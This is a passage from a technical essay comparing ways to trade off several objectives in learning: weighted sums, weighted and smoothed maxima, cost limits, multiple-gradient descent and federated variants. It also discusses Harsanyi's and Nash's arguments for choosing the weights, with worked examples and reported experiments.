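Besides the bell-shaped costs, *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* contains a practical test, in which a network estimates the position and direction of a camera on a moving car:

| Method | Position error (m) | Direction error (°) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 0.25 and 0.75 | 9.927 | 2.177 |
| Weighted sum, 0.5 and 0.5 | 7.840 | 2.306 |
| Weighted sum, 0.75 and 0.25 | 7.585 | 2.621 |
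| Specialised method, favouring direction | 8.411 | 1.771 |
| Specialised method, balanced | 7.724 | 2.156 |
| Specialised method, favouring position | 7.285 | 2.335 |

A result from the specialised method dominates each weighted-sum result. This is poor evidence that the Pareto front is non-convex, because no decision can dominate an exact minimiser of a sum with positive weights. The weighted-sum runs must have stopped short of the minimum or generalised poorly to new data, and better training might have fixed either problem.

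Xin and colleagues tested whether better training closes such gaps. For each pair of languages, they trained 54 models with fixed weights, combining nine weight splits with six learning rates (the step sizes of the training algorithm). They used a small model, with 120 million parameters, to make the conflict worse. For French with Chinese and French with German, every specialised method ended up on the same tradeoff curve as the fixed-weight models, in both training and test loss. In most runs, the specialised methods barely changed their weights during training.

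On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the specialised methods did clearly worse than fixed weights. The loss for labelling objects was about ten times the loss for estimating depth, and most of the best tradeoffs came from giving labelling a weight below 0.2. As with objectives measured in different units, equal weights do not correct for this difference in scale.

Kurin and colleagues nevertheless found equal weights competitive on Cityscapes, CelebA and a simpler set of overlapping digits. With ordinary regularisation, no specialised method consistently did better. However, for Cityscapes they chose the best stage of training separately for each measure of quality, so their figures can come from different versions of the network and do not show how good any single compromise was. They also ran each method only three times on CelebA, too few to rule out small differences.

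Experiments with neural networks suggest that specialised methods help mainly by regularising training. Multiple-gradient descent, for instance, can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, so it may end before the weighted sum reaches its minimum. Stopping ordinary training early had much the same effect on CelebA.

*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) extended the comparison to six kinds of images from the DomainNet dataset, including photographs, paintings and sketches. The smaller of its two networks reached an average accuracy of 46.8% with equal weights, 48.0% with tuned weights and 45.1% with the best specialised method. The larger network, four times as wide, reached 48.8%, 49.3% and 47.0%. The specialised methods were at a disadvantage because they were not designed for several kinds of images with one common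 task.

In the smaller network, tuning the weights lowered accuracy on sketches from 46.6% to 45.0% and on infographics from 20.5% to 19.5%. Tuning raised the average partly by favouring other kinds of images, so neither set of weights dominates the other.

### Why the theory and the comparisons differ

The number of tasks explains part of the discrepancy. The translation and Cityscapes experiments had only two tasks each, and in Hu and colleagues' linear network with two tasks, varying the weights always reaches the whole curve. The weighted sum can fail with two tasks in nonlinear networks, as it does with the bell-shaped costs, but these experiments could not have detected a failure that occurs only with three or more tasks. CelebA has many tasks, but the conflict between their training losses almost disappears in a network that can fit them all.

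The usual measure of performance also favours weighted sums, because most comparisons rank methods by an average over the tasks, which is itself a weighted sum. When the score is an average of the losses, an unsupported outcome can never score best, since some minimiser of that average always scores better. In the three-task example, the lopsided outcome (0.2, 0.8, 0.8) has a lower average loss than the balanced one (0.6 against 0.64), but a higher loss on its worst task (0.8 against 0.64). Studies that report only averages therefore cannot show whether weighted sums miss good compromises.

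Even among specialised methods, the ranking depends on how the final score weights the tasks. When Xin and colleagues gave French a weight of 0.9 and Chinese 0.1 in the score, multiple-gradient descent beat two rivals, but both rivals beat it when the weights were equal. A well-chosen fixed split beat all three methods under every weighting.

Larger models reduce the conflict more reliably than specialised methods do. Specialised methods often need a separate gradient for each task, which in the translation experiments slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. For about the same computing time, Xin and colleagues could train a model with four times as many layers and ordinary fixed weights, and it did better at every point of the trade-off curve. Royer and colleagues likewise found that joint training tends to compare better with separate training as networks grow. But conflicting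 gradients were about as common in large networks as in small ones, and they often became more common late in training while the loss was still falling. Conflicting gradients are therefore poor evidence that the network is missing a compromise.

Results also depend on the tuning budget. Xin and colleagues found that the choice of coarse learning-rate grid changed results six to seven times as much as random variation between runs did. Four earlier papers reported average errors between 8.71% and 9.99% for the plain weighted sum on CelebA, a range wider than the differences in error between most methods. An undertuned baseline can easily make a new method look better.

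Tuning the task weights takes a lot of compute when there are many tasks. Nine settings roughly cover two tasks, but with nine settings for each additional task, six tasks would require 59,049 combinations. Royer and colleagues trained 12 networks in parallel. Every five passes through the data, they replaced the worst quarter with copies of the best quarter, including their task weights, and then changed the copied weights slightly. They also found that task weights ranked similarly in small and large networks of the same type, so a developer can search with a small one.

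Another approach is to train a second network that takes the desired weights as input and outputs a model's parameters, so one training run covers many compromises. Ye and Tang (2025), in *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, do this for participants who trade accuracy against equal treatment of demographic groups. The participants' trade-off curves differ, so the method learns which weights to use when training for each participant. It minimises the largest weighted loss (the weighted max) instead of the weighted sum.

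The comparisons and the theory are compatible. Hu and colleagues do not dispute the findings of Xin and colleagues, but note that the theorem for convex losses cannot explain them because neural network losses are not convex. Royer and colleagues acknowledge that weighted sums miss some compromises in principle, but report that this caused no problem in their experiments. The risk is greatest when the shared part is small for the number of tasks and the weakest task matters most, a combination the large comparisons rarely tested.

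### Language models with several rewards

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning on several rewards, such as a score for helpfulness and a score for harmlessness. The translation results may not carry over to this setting, because Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning, in which each example comes with a correct answer. Kurin and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks. With 10 and with 50 tasks, no specialised method did significantly better than equal weights. For 50 tasks, one run took about 15 hours with equal weights and more than a week with several specialised methods.

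Language models have an advantage over the robot-torque network because they sample their responses at random. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of response y and r_k(y) its score on reward k. The expected reward is the sum of p(y) r_k(y) over all responses, which is linear in the probabilities. A model that could represent every distribution could mix responses in any proportion, so every Pareto-optimal outcome would maximize some weighted sum, though possibly tied with other outcomes.

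Fine-tuning usually also penalises departures from the original model's distribution p_0. A common penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If every cost includes this penalty, the costs are strictly convex in the probabilities, and the ties disappear. With weights that add up to one, the single minimiser is proportional to

p_0(y) exp((π_1 r_1(y) + ... + π_N r_N(y))/β).

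Suppose three responses are equally likely before tuning and have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With equal weights and β = 0.1, the tuned model gives each one-sided response 42% of the time and the balanced one 16% of the time. Each reward then averages about 0.48, more than the 0.4 from always giving the balanced response. But a user who asks only once has an 84% chance of getting a one-sided response.

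Even when the costs are convex in the probabilities, they are generally not convex in the model's parameters, which developers adjust during training. A finite network also cannot represent every distribution. Training may therefore stop at a dominated result even if suitable weights exist, as seems to have happened in Xu and Leung's experiment with a small language model.

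## Rules that reach the compromises a weighted sum misses

In the example with two bell-shaped costs, the even compromise, w = 0, does not minimise the weighted sum for any choice of weights. The agents can still select it by minimising the larger of the two costs, or by minimising one agent's cost while limiting the other's. Multiple-gradient descent, which only takes steps that lower both costs, can also stop at w = 0, but its stopping point depends on where it starts.

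### Minimising the largest weighted cost

The weighted max rule chooses the decision that minimises

max(π_1 J_1(w), π_2 J_2(w), ..., π_N J_N(w)).

Much of the literature calls it Chebyshev or Tchebycheff scalarisation. In the bell-shaped example, agent 1's cost falls and agent 2's rises as w goes from −1 to 1, so the larger weighted cost is smallest where the two are equal. Equal weights therefore select w = 0, where each agent has a cost of 0.632. At w = 0.5 the costs are 0.221 and 0.895, so agent 1 needs about four times agent 2's weight to get that decision:

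| π_1/π_2 | Weighted max selects | Weighted sum selects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.96 or 0.96 |
| 1.84 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 4.04 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 15.7 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With the weighted max, the starting point also no longer matters in this example. Each cost has a single valley, and so does the larger of two such costs, which means that agents following its slope reach the same decision from either side. Neural network costs have many valleys, so an algorithm can get stuck with the weighted max just as it can with the sum.

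To reach a given Pareto-optimal decision w* with positive costs, we can set each weight π_k in proportion to 1/J_k(w*), which makes all the weighted costs at w* equal. Any decision with a smaller maximum would lower every agent's cost, which is impossible because w* is Pareto-optimal, so w* minimises the weighted max. The argument does not use convexity. If an agent's cost can be zero or negative, we first subtract a reference value slightly below that agent's lowest possible cost, which the agents have to find or estimate beforehand.

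*Computing Tchebychev weight space decomposition for multiobjective discrete optimization problems* (Perini, Helfrich and colleagues) compares the weighted sum with the weighted maximum on a problem with three objectives and 69 Pareto-optimal outcomes. The map of weights for the sum contains only 20 of these outcomes, while the map for the maximum contains all 69.

The guarantee in the other direction is weaker. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015) note in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* that the weighted max always gives a weakly Pareto-optimal decision, but not always a Pareto-optimal one. For the decisions a, b and c with cost pairs (1, 5), (1, 3) and (2, 2), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give both a and b a weighted max of 0.9, although b dominates a. Agent 2's higher cost under a does not change the max because agent 1 has the larger weighted cost in both cases.

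Adding a small multiple of the plain sum of the costs breaks such ties. With a multiple of 0.01, the totals are 0.96 for a and 0.94 for b. If the minimiser is unique, as it is for positive weights in the bell-shaped example, it is Pareto optimal without a tie-breaker.

### Smoothing the maximum

The maximum has a kink where the largest cost changes from one agent's to another's, and the compromise usually lies at that kink. With weights of 1/2 in the bell-shaped example, the slope jumps from −0.37 to 0.37 at w = 0, so an algorithm with a step-size of 0.1 jumps back and forth across w = 0 in steps of about 0.04. A smaller step-size would shrink these jumps but slow progress. For convex costs, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the minimum grows like 1/ε² for a function with kinks and like 1/ε for a smooth one.

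Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, therefore replace the maximum with

ν ln(exp(π_1 J_1(w)/ν) + ... + exp(π_N J_N(w)/ν)),

where ν > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. (The costs here are those left after subtracting any reference values.) The result is never below the true maximum and exceeds it by at most ν ln N, which is 0.07 for two agents and ν = 0.1. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the agents' gradients, in which agent k's weight is π_k times its share of the sum of exponentials. The worst-off agent's share grows as its cost rises, so the weights adjust themselves during training.

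Smoothing also removes solutions that are only weakly Pareto optimal. When every weight is positive, lowering any agent's cost lowers the smoothed maximum, so its minimisers are Pareto optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends this result to reinforcement learning and shows that, under certain conditions, the smoothed rule finds all the Pareto-optimal policies and no others.

Too much smoothing turns the rule back into a weighted sum. With equal weights in the bell-shaped example, w = 0 is the minimiser only if ν is below about 0.37. Above that value, w = 0 is a local maximum, as it is for the weighted sum. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the smoothed rule can reach every Pareto-optimal decision once ν is small enough. Smoothing still shifts the answer slightly. With ν = 0.01, the weights that should select w = 0.5 give about 0.53.

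They tested the rule with equal weights on neural networks that learn several tasks. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, a network labels objects, estimates depth and predicts the orientation of surfaces. Compared with a separate network for each task, average performance changed as follows:

| Rule | Average change |
|---|---|
| Smoothed maximum | +8.54% |
| Plain maximum | −5.67% |
| Equally weighted sum | +0.88% |
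| Best specialised gradient method | +8.91% |

The average does not show that the smoothed maximum did worse than the separate network on one task, with a mean orientation error of 26.6° against 25.0°. On QM9, a set of molecules with 11 properties to predict, the smoothed maximum matched the best specialised method, which took 4.6 times as long to train, but every joint method did much worse than separate networks. The weighted sums in these comparisons also used equal or random weights, and tuned weights would have been a harder test.

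### How well a weighted sum can approximate the maximum

Minimising a weighted sum is often easier than minimising the weighted maximum, but it can leave the largest weighted cost higher. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the costs are non-negative and both rules use the same weights, the largest weighted cost under the sum is at most N times the smallest possible.

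To prove this, let m be the smallest possible weighted max. At the decision that achieves it, each of the N weighted costs is at most m, so their sum is at most Nm. The minimiser of the weighted sum has a sum no larger than Nm, and its largest weighted cost cannot exceed its sum, so that cost is at most Nm.

The bound is nearly tight. Suppose two agents choose among decisions with cost pairs (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.51, 0.51). With equal weights, the sum selects one of the first two, so the worse-off agent has a cost of 1 instead of 0.51. No other weights select the third decision either, because it is unsupported. The gap is smaller in the bell-shaped example, where the sum leaves one agent with a cost of 0.978 instead of 0.632, or 55% more.

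Kalavadia and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the weights for which the sum comes closest to a given weighted max when the decisions are a robot's paths through a graph. Their proof adds one objective for each link in the graph, equal to 1 if the path uses the link and 0 otherwise. No path then dominates another, and every path minimises some weighted sum. Finding the best weights for the sum would therefore solve the weighted max problem, which is NP-hard for paths. The construction does not apply directly to agents that adjust a continuous w by gradient steps, for whom minimising the weighted max is not fundamentally harder than minimising the sum.

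A path that minimises no weighted sum can still consist of pieces that each minimise one. One path-planning algorithm uses this fact. It repeatedly removes a stretch of the current path and reconnects the ends by minimising a weighted sum with new weights. It found paths of similar quality to those of earlier weighted max planners, 10 to 100 times faster.

### Limiting the other agents' costs

Another rule minimises one agent's cost and sets a limit c_k on each of the others:

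minimise J_2(w) subject to J_1(w) ≤ c_1.

This is the epsilon-constraint method. In the bell-shaped example, a limit of 0.632 on J_1 allows only decisions from 0 to 2. Agent 2's cost rises throughout this range, so the solution is w = 0. Lowering the limit to 0.221 gives w = 0.5.

We can reach any Pareto-optimal decision w* by setting each limit to J_k(w*), because a decision that met these limits and gave the remaining agent a better result would dominate w*. Conversely, every solution is weakly Pareto optimal, and a unique solution is Pareto optimal. With a limit of 5 on agent 2's cost, for example, decisions a and b tie again.

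An agent that knows what it can tolerate can state a limit more easily than a weight, but limits can be impossible to meet, like the earlier limits of 2 and 5 in the convex example. Minimising a third agent's cost under those limits would have no solution.

A network can enforce a limit on agent 1's cost with a Lagrange multiplier λ. The agents minimise J_2(w) + λJ_1(w), raising λ while J_1 is above its limit and lowering it, though never below zero, while J_1 is below. In the convex example, a limit of 1 on agent 1's cost gives w = 1, and λ settles at 3. This is the weight ratio that selects w = 1 in the weighted sum, but the agents find it by adjusting λ instead of choosing it in advance. If no w can meet all the limits, the multipliers grow without bound.

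Prices alone are not enough for the bell-shaped costs. The right price at w = 0 is 1, but J_1 + J_2 has a local maximum there, so the agents drift towards one end, the price changes in response, and the estimate swings away instead of settling. Adding a penalty of (b/2)(J_1(w) − c_1)² fixes this when b is above about 2.72, because the penalty then adds enough upward curvature to make w = 0 a local minimum.

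If each limit applies to a single agent's cost, the network has little extra to do, because agent 1 can calculate both the multiplier λ and the penalty from its own cost and scale its own gradient accordingly. The multiplier also corrects for unequal influence. If agent 1 has three times agent 2's influence in the convex example, λ settles at 1 instead of 3, and the decision is still w = 1.

No agent alone can tell whether the group meets a limit on several agents' combined loss. Each agent therefore needs an estimate of the limit's shared Lagrange multiplier, which it can average with its neighbours' estimates in every round. This adds one number per limit to each message, which is negligible when the model has millions of parameters.

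### Steps that lower every cost

Multiple-gradient descent needs neither weights nor limits in advance. At each step it finds the non-negative weights α_k, adding up to one, that minimise

‖α_1∇J_1(w) + ... + α_N∇J_N(w)‖²,

and moves against the resulting vector g. Because g is the shortest vector that any mixture of the gradients can produce, its inner product with each gradient is at least ‖g‖². Otherwise, mixing in a little more of that gradient would give a shorter vector. A small step of size μ therefore lowers every cost by at least about μ‖g‖². If g is zero, w is Pareto stationary and the method stops. For convex costs, *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* notes that such a point is at least weakly Pareto optimal.

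If the method starts at w = 6 in the convex example, both gradients are positive and agent 2's is shorter, so the method follows agent 2's gradient down to w = 4. If it starts at −2, it follows agent 1's gradient up to w = 0. If it starts anywhere from 0 to 4, the gradients can cancel, so it stays where it is. The method always reaches a Pareto-optimal decision, but the agents have no control over which one.

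The same happens with the bell-shaped costs for starting points from −1 to 1. The method can therefore stop at w = 0, but only if it starts there. It can also be very slow when one cost is nearly flat. At w = 2, agent 2's gradient is 0.0007 and agent 1's is 0.74, so the method uses agent 2's. A step on the equally weighted sum would be about 500 times as long.

With many parameters, the method usually moves some distance before it stops, but the starting point still affects the result. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning*, repeated runs from random starting points reached only solutions in the middle of the tradeoff curve.

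That paper adds a way to state preferences. Its algorithm divides the cost plot into sectors, using several directions drawn from the origin, and assigns one sector to each run. A run first moves into its sector and then takes steps that lower all the costs without leaving it. In the bell-shaped example, with one direction along each axis and one halfway between them, the middle sector contains the Pareto-optimal decisions from about −0.35 to 0.35. A run that starts at w = 0.8 enters the sector at about 0.35 and stops there. A preference therefore selects a range of compromises, which narrows as the number of directions grows.

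The sectors can also block useful steps. A run that starts at w = 1.8 is already in the middle sector, and moving left would lower both costs. But agent 1's cost falls faster, so the run reaches the edge of the sector at about w = 1.73. It stops there with costs of (0.41, 1.00), although w = 0.35 is in the same sector and dominates that decision.

*Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (Askin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) instead lets users specify the ratio of the final costs by choosing numbers r_k. Its algorithm aims for a decision where r_1J_1 = ... = r_NJ_N. If these products are too unequal, it takes a step that makes them more equal. Otherwise, it takes a step that lowers the costs. Equal r_k would give w = 0 in the bell-shaped example, the same decision as the weighted max with equal weights.

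In the experiments with neural networks, the losses followed moderate preferences when the tasks were similarly hard, but did not fully follow very uneven ones. The method can help the harder of two tasks. For images that combine a photograph with a handwritten digit, equal preferences raised accuracy on the photographs from 57.4% to 63.6%, but lowered accuracy on the digits from 96.8% to 89.1%.

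### Why a sum splits across agents and a maximum does not

A weighted sum suits a network of agents because its gradient is the weighted sum of their gradients, so no agent needs to know any other agent's loss.

The gradient of a maximum of weighted costs is the gradient of the largest one alone. With equal weights, only agent 2 should therefore take a step at w = 0.5 in the bell-shaped example. But agent 1 observes only its own cost, 0.221, so it can't determine whether another agent has a higher cost. If both agents step, they descend the gradient of the sum, and w drifts to about 0.96.

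Min-max federated learning solves this with a server that compares the costs. The largest cost equals the largest value that α_1J_1 + ... + α_NJ_N can take for non-negative weights that add up to one, so the server can gradually raise the weights of the agents with higher costs while the agents train on the weighted sum. This adds one number per agent to the communication in each round. But in the bell-shaped example, changing the weights gradually fails for the same reason as changing a price gradually, and the estimate swings away from w = 0. The smoothed maximum avoids this if ν is small enough, because its weights respond to the costs immediately.

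*Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* applies the smoothed maximum to several models. The server keeps K models, each participant uses the one that suits it best, and the rule minimises the largest resulting loss. *Few for Many* (2024) introduced this extension of the smoothed maximum to sets of solutions, and it becomes the ordinary smoothed maximum when K = 1. Every participant uploads K gradients and K losses in each round, so keeping three models instead of one triples the upload.

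With three models and 20 participants, the method reached 53.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The best alternative reached 46.7% and federated averaging 31.1%. In a test on skin lesions from six medical centres, the lowest accuracy at any centre was 55.4%, compared with 48.5% for federated averaging and 54.2% for the closest competing method.

Something other than the maximum may explain these gains. On CIFAR-10, a single model trained with the smoothed rule reached 91.3%, against 61.2% for federated averaging. Both methods give every participant the same model, so the 30-point gap probably reflects some other difference in training. The implementation also multiplies each participant's loss by its share of the data, which works against protecting the worst-off. If two hospitals with 3,000 and 1,000 records have equal weighted losses, the smaller hospital's unweighted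 loss is three times the larger one's.

A network can also minimise the smoothed maximum without a server. The logarithm does not affect which decision is best, so the agents can minimise

exp(π_1J_1(w)/ν) + ... + exp(π_NJ_N(w)/ν).

Each agent can compute its own term of this sum, so it runs the usual diffusion strategy with its exponential in place of its cost, and the messages stay the same size. Unequal influence changes the result much less than with a weighted sum. In the bell-shaped example with ν = 0.1, giving agent 1 three times agent 2's influence moves the result from 0 to 0.21, whereas the weighted sum would move it to 0.99.

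The drawback is that the exponentials can become very large. As w goes from 0 to 1, the factor that multiplies agent 2's gradient grows about sixfold for ν = 0.1 but about 40 million-fold for ν = 0.01, which is too large a change for any constant step-size. Noisy cost estimates also cause bias, because the average of an exponential differs from the exponential of the average.

### Multiple-gradient descent with many participants

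The weights in multiple-gradient descent depend on the inner products between the agents' gradients, so they can't be computed from the costs alone. If each agent has one objective, a server can calculate these inner products from the gradients it already receives. Without a server, the agents would have to pass information about all N gradients through the network in every round.

Most published federated versions address a different case, in which every participant has data for all the objectives. In the earliest, FSMGDA, each participant trains separately on each objective and uploads one update per objective, so with 11 objectives the upload is 11 times the size of the model.

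Askin and colleagues reduce this upload with an algorithm called FedCMOO. Each participant compresses its gradients for all the objectives into a message the size of one model. The server uses these messages to estimate the inner products, calculates the weights and sends them back. The participants then train on the weighted sum and upload a single update. Each participant therefore uploads about two model-sized messages per round, however many objectives there are. This doesn't reduce the upload with two objectives, but it cuts it by a factor of about 5 with 11 objectives and about 20 with 40.

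Training on the weighted sum also keeps each participant's model from drifting in a different direction for each objective. FSMGDA was far less accurate than FedCMOO on the 40 CelebA tasks.

Zhao, You and colleagues (2026), in *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization*, accept the larger upload in exchange for faster convergence. Their algorithm, FSMGDA-M-VR, evaluates each gradient at both the current and the previous shared model on the same data, so each local step needs two gradient evaluations per objective instead of one. Subtracting one gradient from the other removes much of the sampling noise from the measured change, which the algorithm uses to update a running estimate of the gradient. The expected squared length of the shortest combined gradient shrinks like T^(−2/3) over T rounds, compared with T^(−1/2) for FSMGDA and FedCMOO. Ignoring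 constants, reaching a value of 0.01 takes 1,000 rounds instead of 10,000.

The measured gains are smaller. The table gives the final accuracy on the two tasks in each test, averaged over ten runs with 100 participants:

| Method | Digit / clothing item | First / second digit | Photograph / digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSMGDA | 93.2% / 73.4% | 91.1% / 87.1% | 54.2% / 93.3% |
| FedCMOO | 94.9% / 77.5% | 94.3% / 91.1% | 55.2% / 93.7% |
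| FSMGDA-M-VR | 96.4% / 76.0% | 94.5% / 91.1% | 57.2% / 96.0% |

In the first test, FSMGDA-M-VR did better than FedCMOO on digits and worse on clothing. The two were practically equal in the second, and FSMGDA-M-VR did better on both tasks in the third. All three tests have only two objectives, so they do not show how much of a burden the larger upload would be with many. The theorem also guarantees only approximate Pareto stationarity.

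Askin and colleagues also compared these methods with a plain average of the losses, deliberately using different kinds of loss for the two tasks. On images with two digits, the average reached 10.5% accuracy on the first digit, about the same as random guessing, and 93.4% on the second. FedCMOO reached 95.0% and 70.3%. As on Cityscapes, the losses had different scales, so tuned weights might have closed the gap.

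In *SANet*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) study three agents with different objectives that train a partly shared model. Each agent handles a different layer of a wireless network, with tasks such as predicting traffic or the state of the radio channel. Adjusting the weights during training reduced the error caused by conflicting objectives by up to 83.8% compared with fixed weights. Xiao and colleagues also prove a tradeoff between this error, the error left by incomplete training and the error on new data, so a large reduction in conflict may not improve the agents' predictions.

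## Choosing the weights by fairness or bargaining

Methods that use a weighted max, limits on costs or preferred cost ratios can reach compromises that a weighted sum misses, but the agents still have to choose the weights, limits or ratios. Pareto optimality does not help with this choice, because every point on the tradeoff curve is Pareto optimal. Economists have tried to settle it with principles of fairness and a theory of bargaining.

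### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued from three premises that a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Utility is a number that is higher for better outcomes, so an agent's utility here is the negative of its cost.

Each agent must rank lotteries by expected utility. An agent with cost w² must therefore be indifferent between a certain cost of 4 and a coin toss between costs of 0 and 8. An agent that is averse to large errors would prefer the certain 4, so w² would be the wrong cost function for it.

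The group must also rank lotteries by expected utility, as if it were a single rational decision maker. Its preferences must therefore satisfy the independence axiom, which says that if the group prefers one lottery to another, it must still prefer the first after mixing both with the same chance of the same third outcome.

Under the Pareto condition, the group is indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. If at least one member prefers the first lottery and none prefers the second, the group prefers the first.

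Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a short proof. Scale each member's utility so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, and let G(u_1, u_2) be the group's utility, with G(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives the members (u_1, u_2) or (0, 0), and the other gives them (u_1, 0) or (0, u_2). Member 1 has an even chance of u_1 or 0 in both tosses, and member 2 has an even chance of u_2 or 0. Both members are indifferent, so the group is too, and

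G(u_1, u_2) = G(u_1, 0) + G(0, u_2).

Member 1 is also indifferent between u_1 for certain and a lottery that gives 1 with probability u_1 and 0 otherwise. If member 2 stays at 0 in both cases, the group must again be indifferent, so G(u_1, 0) = u_1 G(1, 0). The same holds for member 2, and therefore

G(u_1, u_2) = G(1, 0) u_1 + G(0, 1) u_2.

Each weight is the value the group places on giving that member its best outcome and the other its worst. The proof assumes that every combination of outcomes is possible. This is not true in the running example, where no decision gives both agents a cost of 0. Longer proofs avoid this assumption, but the weights may then not be unique.

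The earlier converse theorem for convex costs gives separate weights for each Pareto-optimal decision. Harsanyi's conclusion is stronger because a single set of weights has to rank all decisions and all lotteries over them.

### Diamond's objection about fair lotteries

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the group need not follow expected utility theory. Suppose a government has one indivisible good and two identical people, A and B, who both want it. It can give the good to A or toss a coin for it. If the government is indifferent between A and B as recipients, the independence axiom implies that it is also indifferent between the two policies. With equal weights, the expected sum of utilities is the same in both cases. Diamond considered the coin toss better because it gives B a fair chance.

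Harsanyi answered in 1975 that a group should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Amartya Sen replied that this assumes the point in dispute, since Diamond's example tests whether those standards suit groups.

Harsanyi also argued that artificial lotteries are superfluous because the accidents of birth already amount to a "great biological lottery". Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, accept that nature's lottery can be as fair as a government's. In their theory, though, the group needs a coin toss only if it is still indifferent between the outcomes after accounting for past luck. Their view seems better. If A and B already had equal chances, a second draw adds nothing, but this does not show that equal chances have no value.

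Another worry is that the loser could always ask for another toss. Epstein and Segal answer with an example in which two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The group maximises the product of their expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each has an expected utility of 7.

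Suppose person 1 wins the toss. The planned split now gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24, while giving all the money to person 2 gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A group that forgot the toss would break its promise. If it also counts what would have happened had person 2 won, it maximises

u_1 u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2,

which is 172 for the planned split and 156 for the alternative. The loser gets less weight after the toss because the loser had an equal chance of winning.

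Agents that prefer the weighted max must also give up one of Harsanyi's premises. Suppose the group in the example with two bell-shaped costs minimises the larger cost. If it applies this rule to final costs, it prefers w = 0, where the larger cost is 0.632, to a coin toss between w = −1 and w = 1, where the larger cost is always 0.982. But both agents prefer the toss, which gives each an expected cost of 0.491, so the group violates the Pareto condition. If it applies the rule to expected costs, it prefers the toss to either w = −1 or w = 1. Since it is indifferent between those two points, it violates the independence axiom, as in Diamond's example. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, describe the same conflict between equality of final outcomes and equality of prospects.

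### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist but does not determine them. Mongin and Pivato explain that the weights depend on which utility function represents each member. Preferences over lotteries determine a utility function except for its unit and zero point. Changing the unit has the same effect as changing the weight, so some choice of units makes all the weights equal. Equal weights are therefore meaningless unless the agents can compare one agent's cost with another's.

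Harsanyi acknowledged in 1955 that different observers would weight the members differently. He also argued that a rational and impartial person must act as if comparing people's utilities, even without enough facts to do so objectively. Any effective weights in a network also imply such a comparison. However, his argument does not help in choosing which comparison to make.

Impartiality narrows the choice of weights if we can already compare how well off people are. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if swapping any two members' levels of well-being leaves an outcome equally good, then all members share one utility scale and have equal weights. Harsanyi reached the same result by imagining an observer with an equal chance of being anyone. For the hospitals, this does not settle the earlier question, because the observer could have an equal chance of being any patient or any hospital.

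Sen objected that utilities derived from lotteries may reflect attitudes to risk rather than well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, two people with 5 units each have a total utility of 4.47, while 10 units for one and none for the other give 3.16, although total well-being is 10 in both cases. Maximising the sum of utilities is therefore not the same as maximising total well-being. A cost function that accurately describes an agent's choices under risk can still be a poor measure of how much the agent suffers.

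### Nash bargaining

Bargaining theory avoids comparing the agents' costs and asks what each would get without an agreement. Let d_k be agent k's cost if negotiations fail, so that its gain from a decision w is d_k − J_k(w). In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the decision that maximises the product of the gains,

(d_1 − J_1(w)) × ... × (d_N − J_N(w)),

among the decisions from which every agent gains. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. The outcome is Pareto optimal, agents in identical positions get identical gains, the units and zero points of the utilities do not matter, and removing options that the agents would not have chosen changes nothing.

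To find the implied weights, we take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum. At the best decision the gradient of that sum is zero, so

∇J_1(w)/(d_1 − J_1(w)) + ... + ∇J_N(w)/(d_N − J_N(w)) = 0.

This is the stationarity condition for a weighted sum with weights

π_k = 1/(d_k − J_k(w)).

If the costs are convex, the Nash solution therefore minimises that weighted sum. But the weights depend on the solution, so nobody can set them in advance.

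In the running example, suppose that without an agreement agent 1 would have a cost of 4 and agent 2 a cost of 16. The product of the gains is

(4 − w²)(16 − (w − 4)²),

and setting its derivative to zero gives w³ − 6w² − 2w + 8 = 0. The only root at which both agents gain is about 1.09. The costs there are about 1.19 and 8.48, so the gains are 2.81 and 7.52 and the weight ratio π_1/π_2 is 7.52/2.81, or about 2.67.

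Equal weights would give w = 2 and costs of (4, 4). Agent 2 would gain 12 but agent 1 would gain nothing, so agent 1 would have no reason to cooperate. Only decisions between 0 and 2 benefit both agents.

The table shows how agent 1's cost without agreement changes the result when agent 2's stays at 16:

| d_1 | Decision w | J_1 | J_2 | π_1/π_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 8.48 | 2.67 |
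| 2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 10.34 | 4.09 |

Agent 1 gets more weight the better it can do alone. This weighting makes agreement attractive to both agents, but it is hard to call fair, because a large hospital that could train a good model by itself would get a better compromise than a small one that needs help.

If agent 2 reports its costs in another unit, d_2 and J_2 change by the same factor, so the solution stays the same, unlike that of a weighted sum. But the rule therefore also ignores real differences in how much each agent has at stake, as happens with normalised costs.

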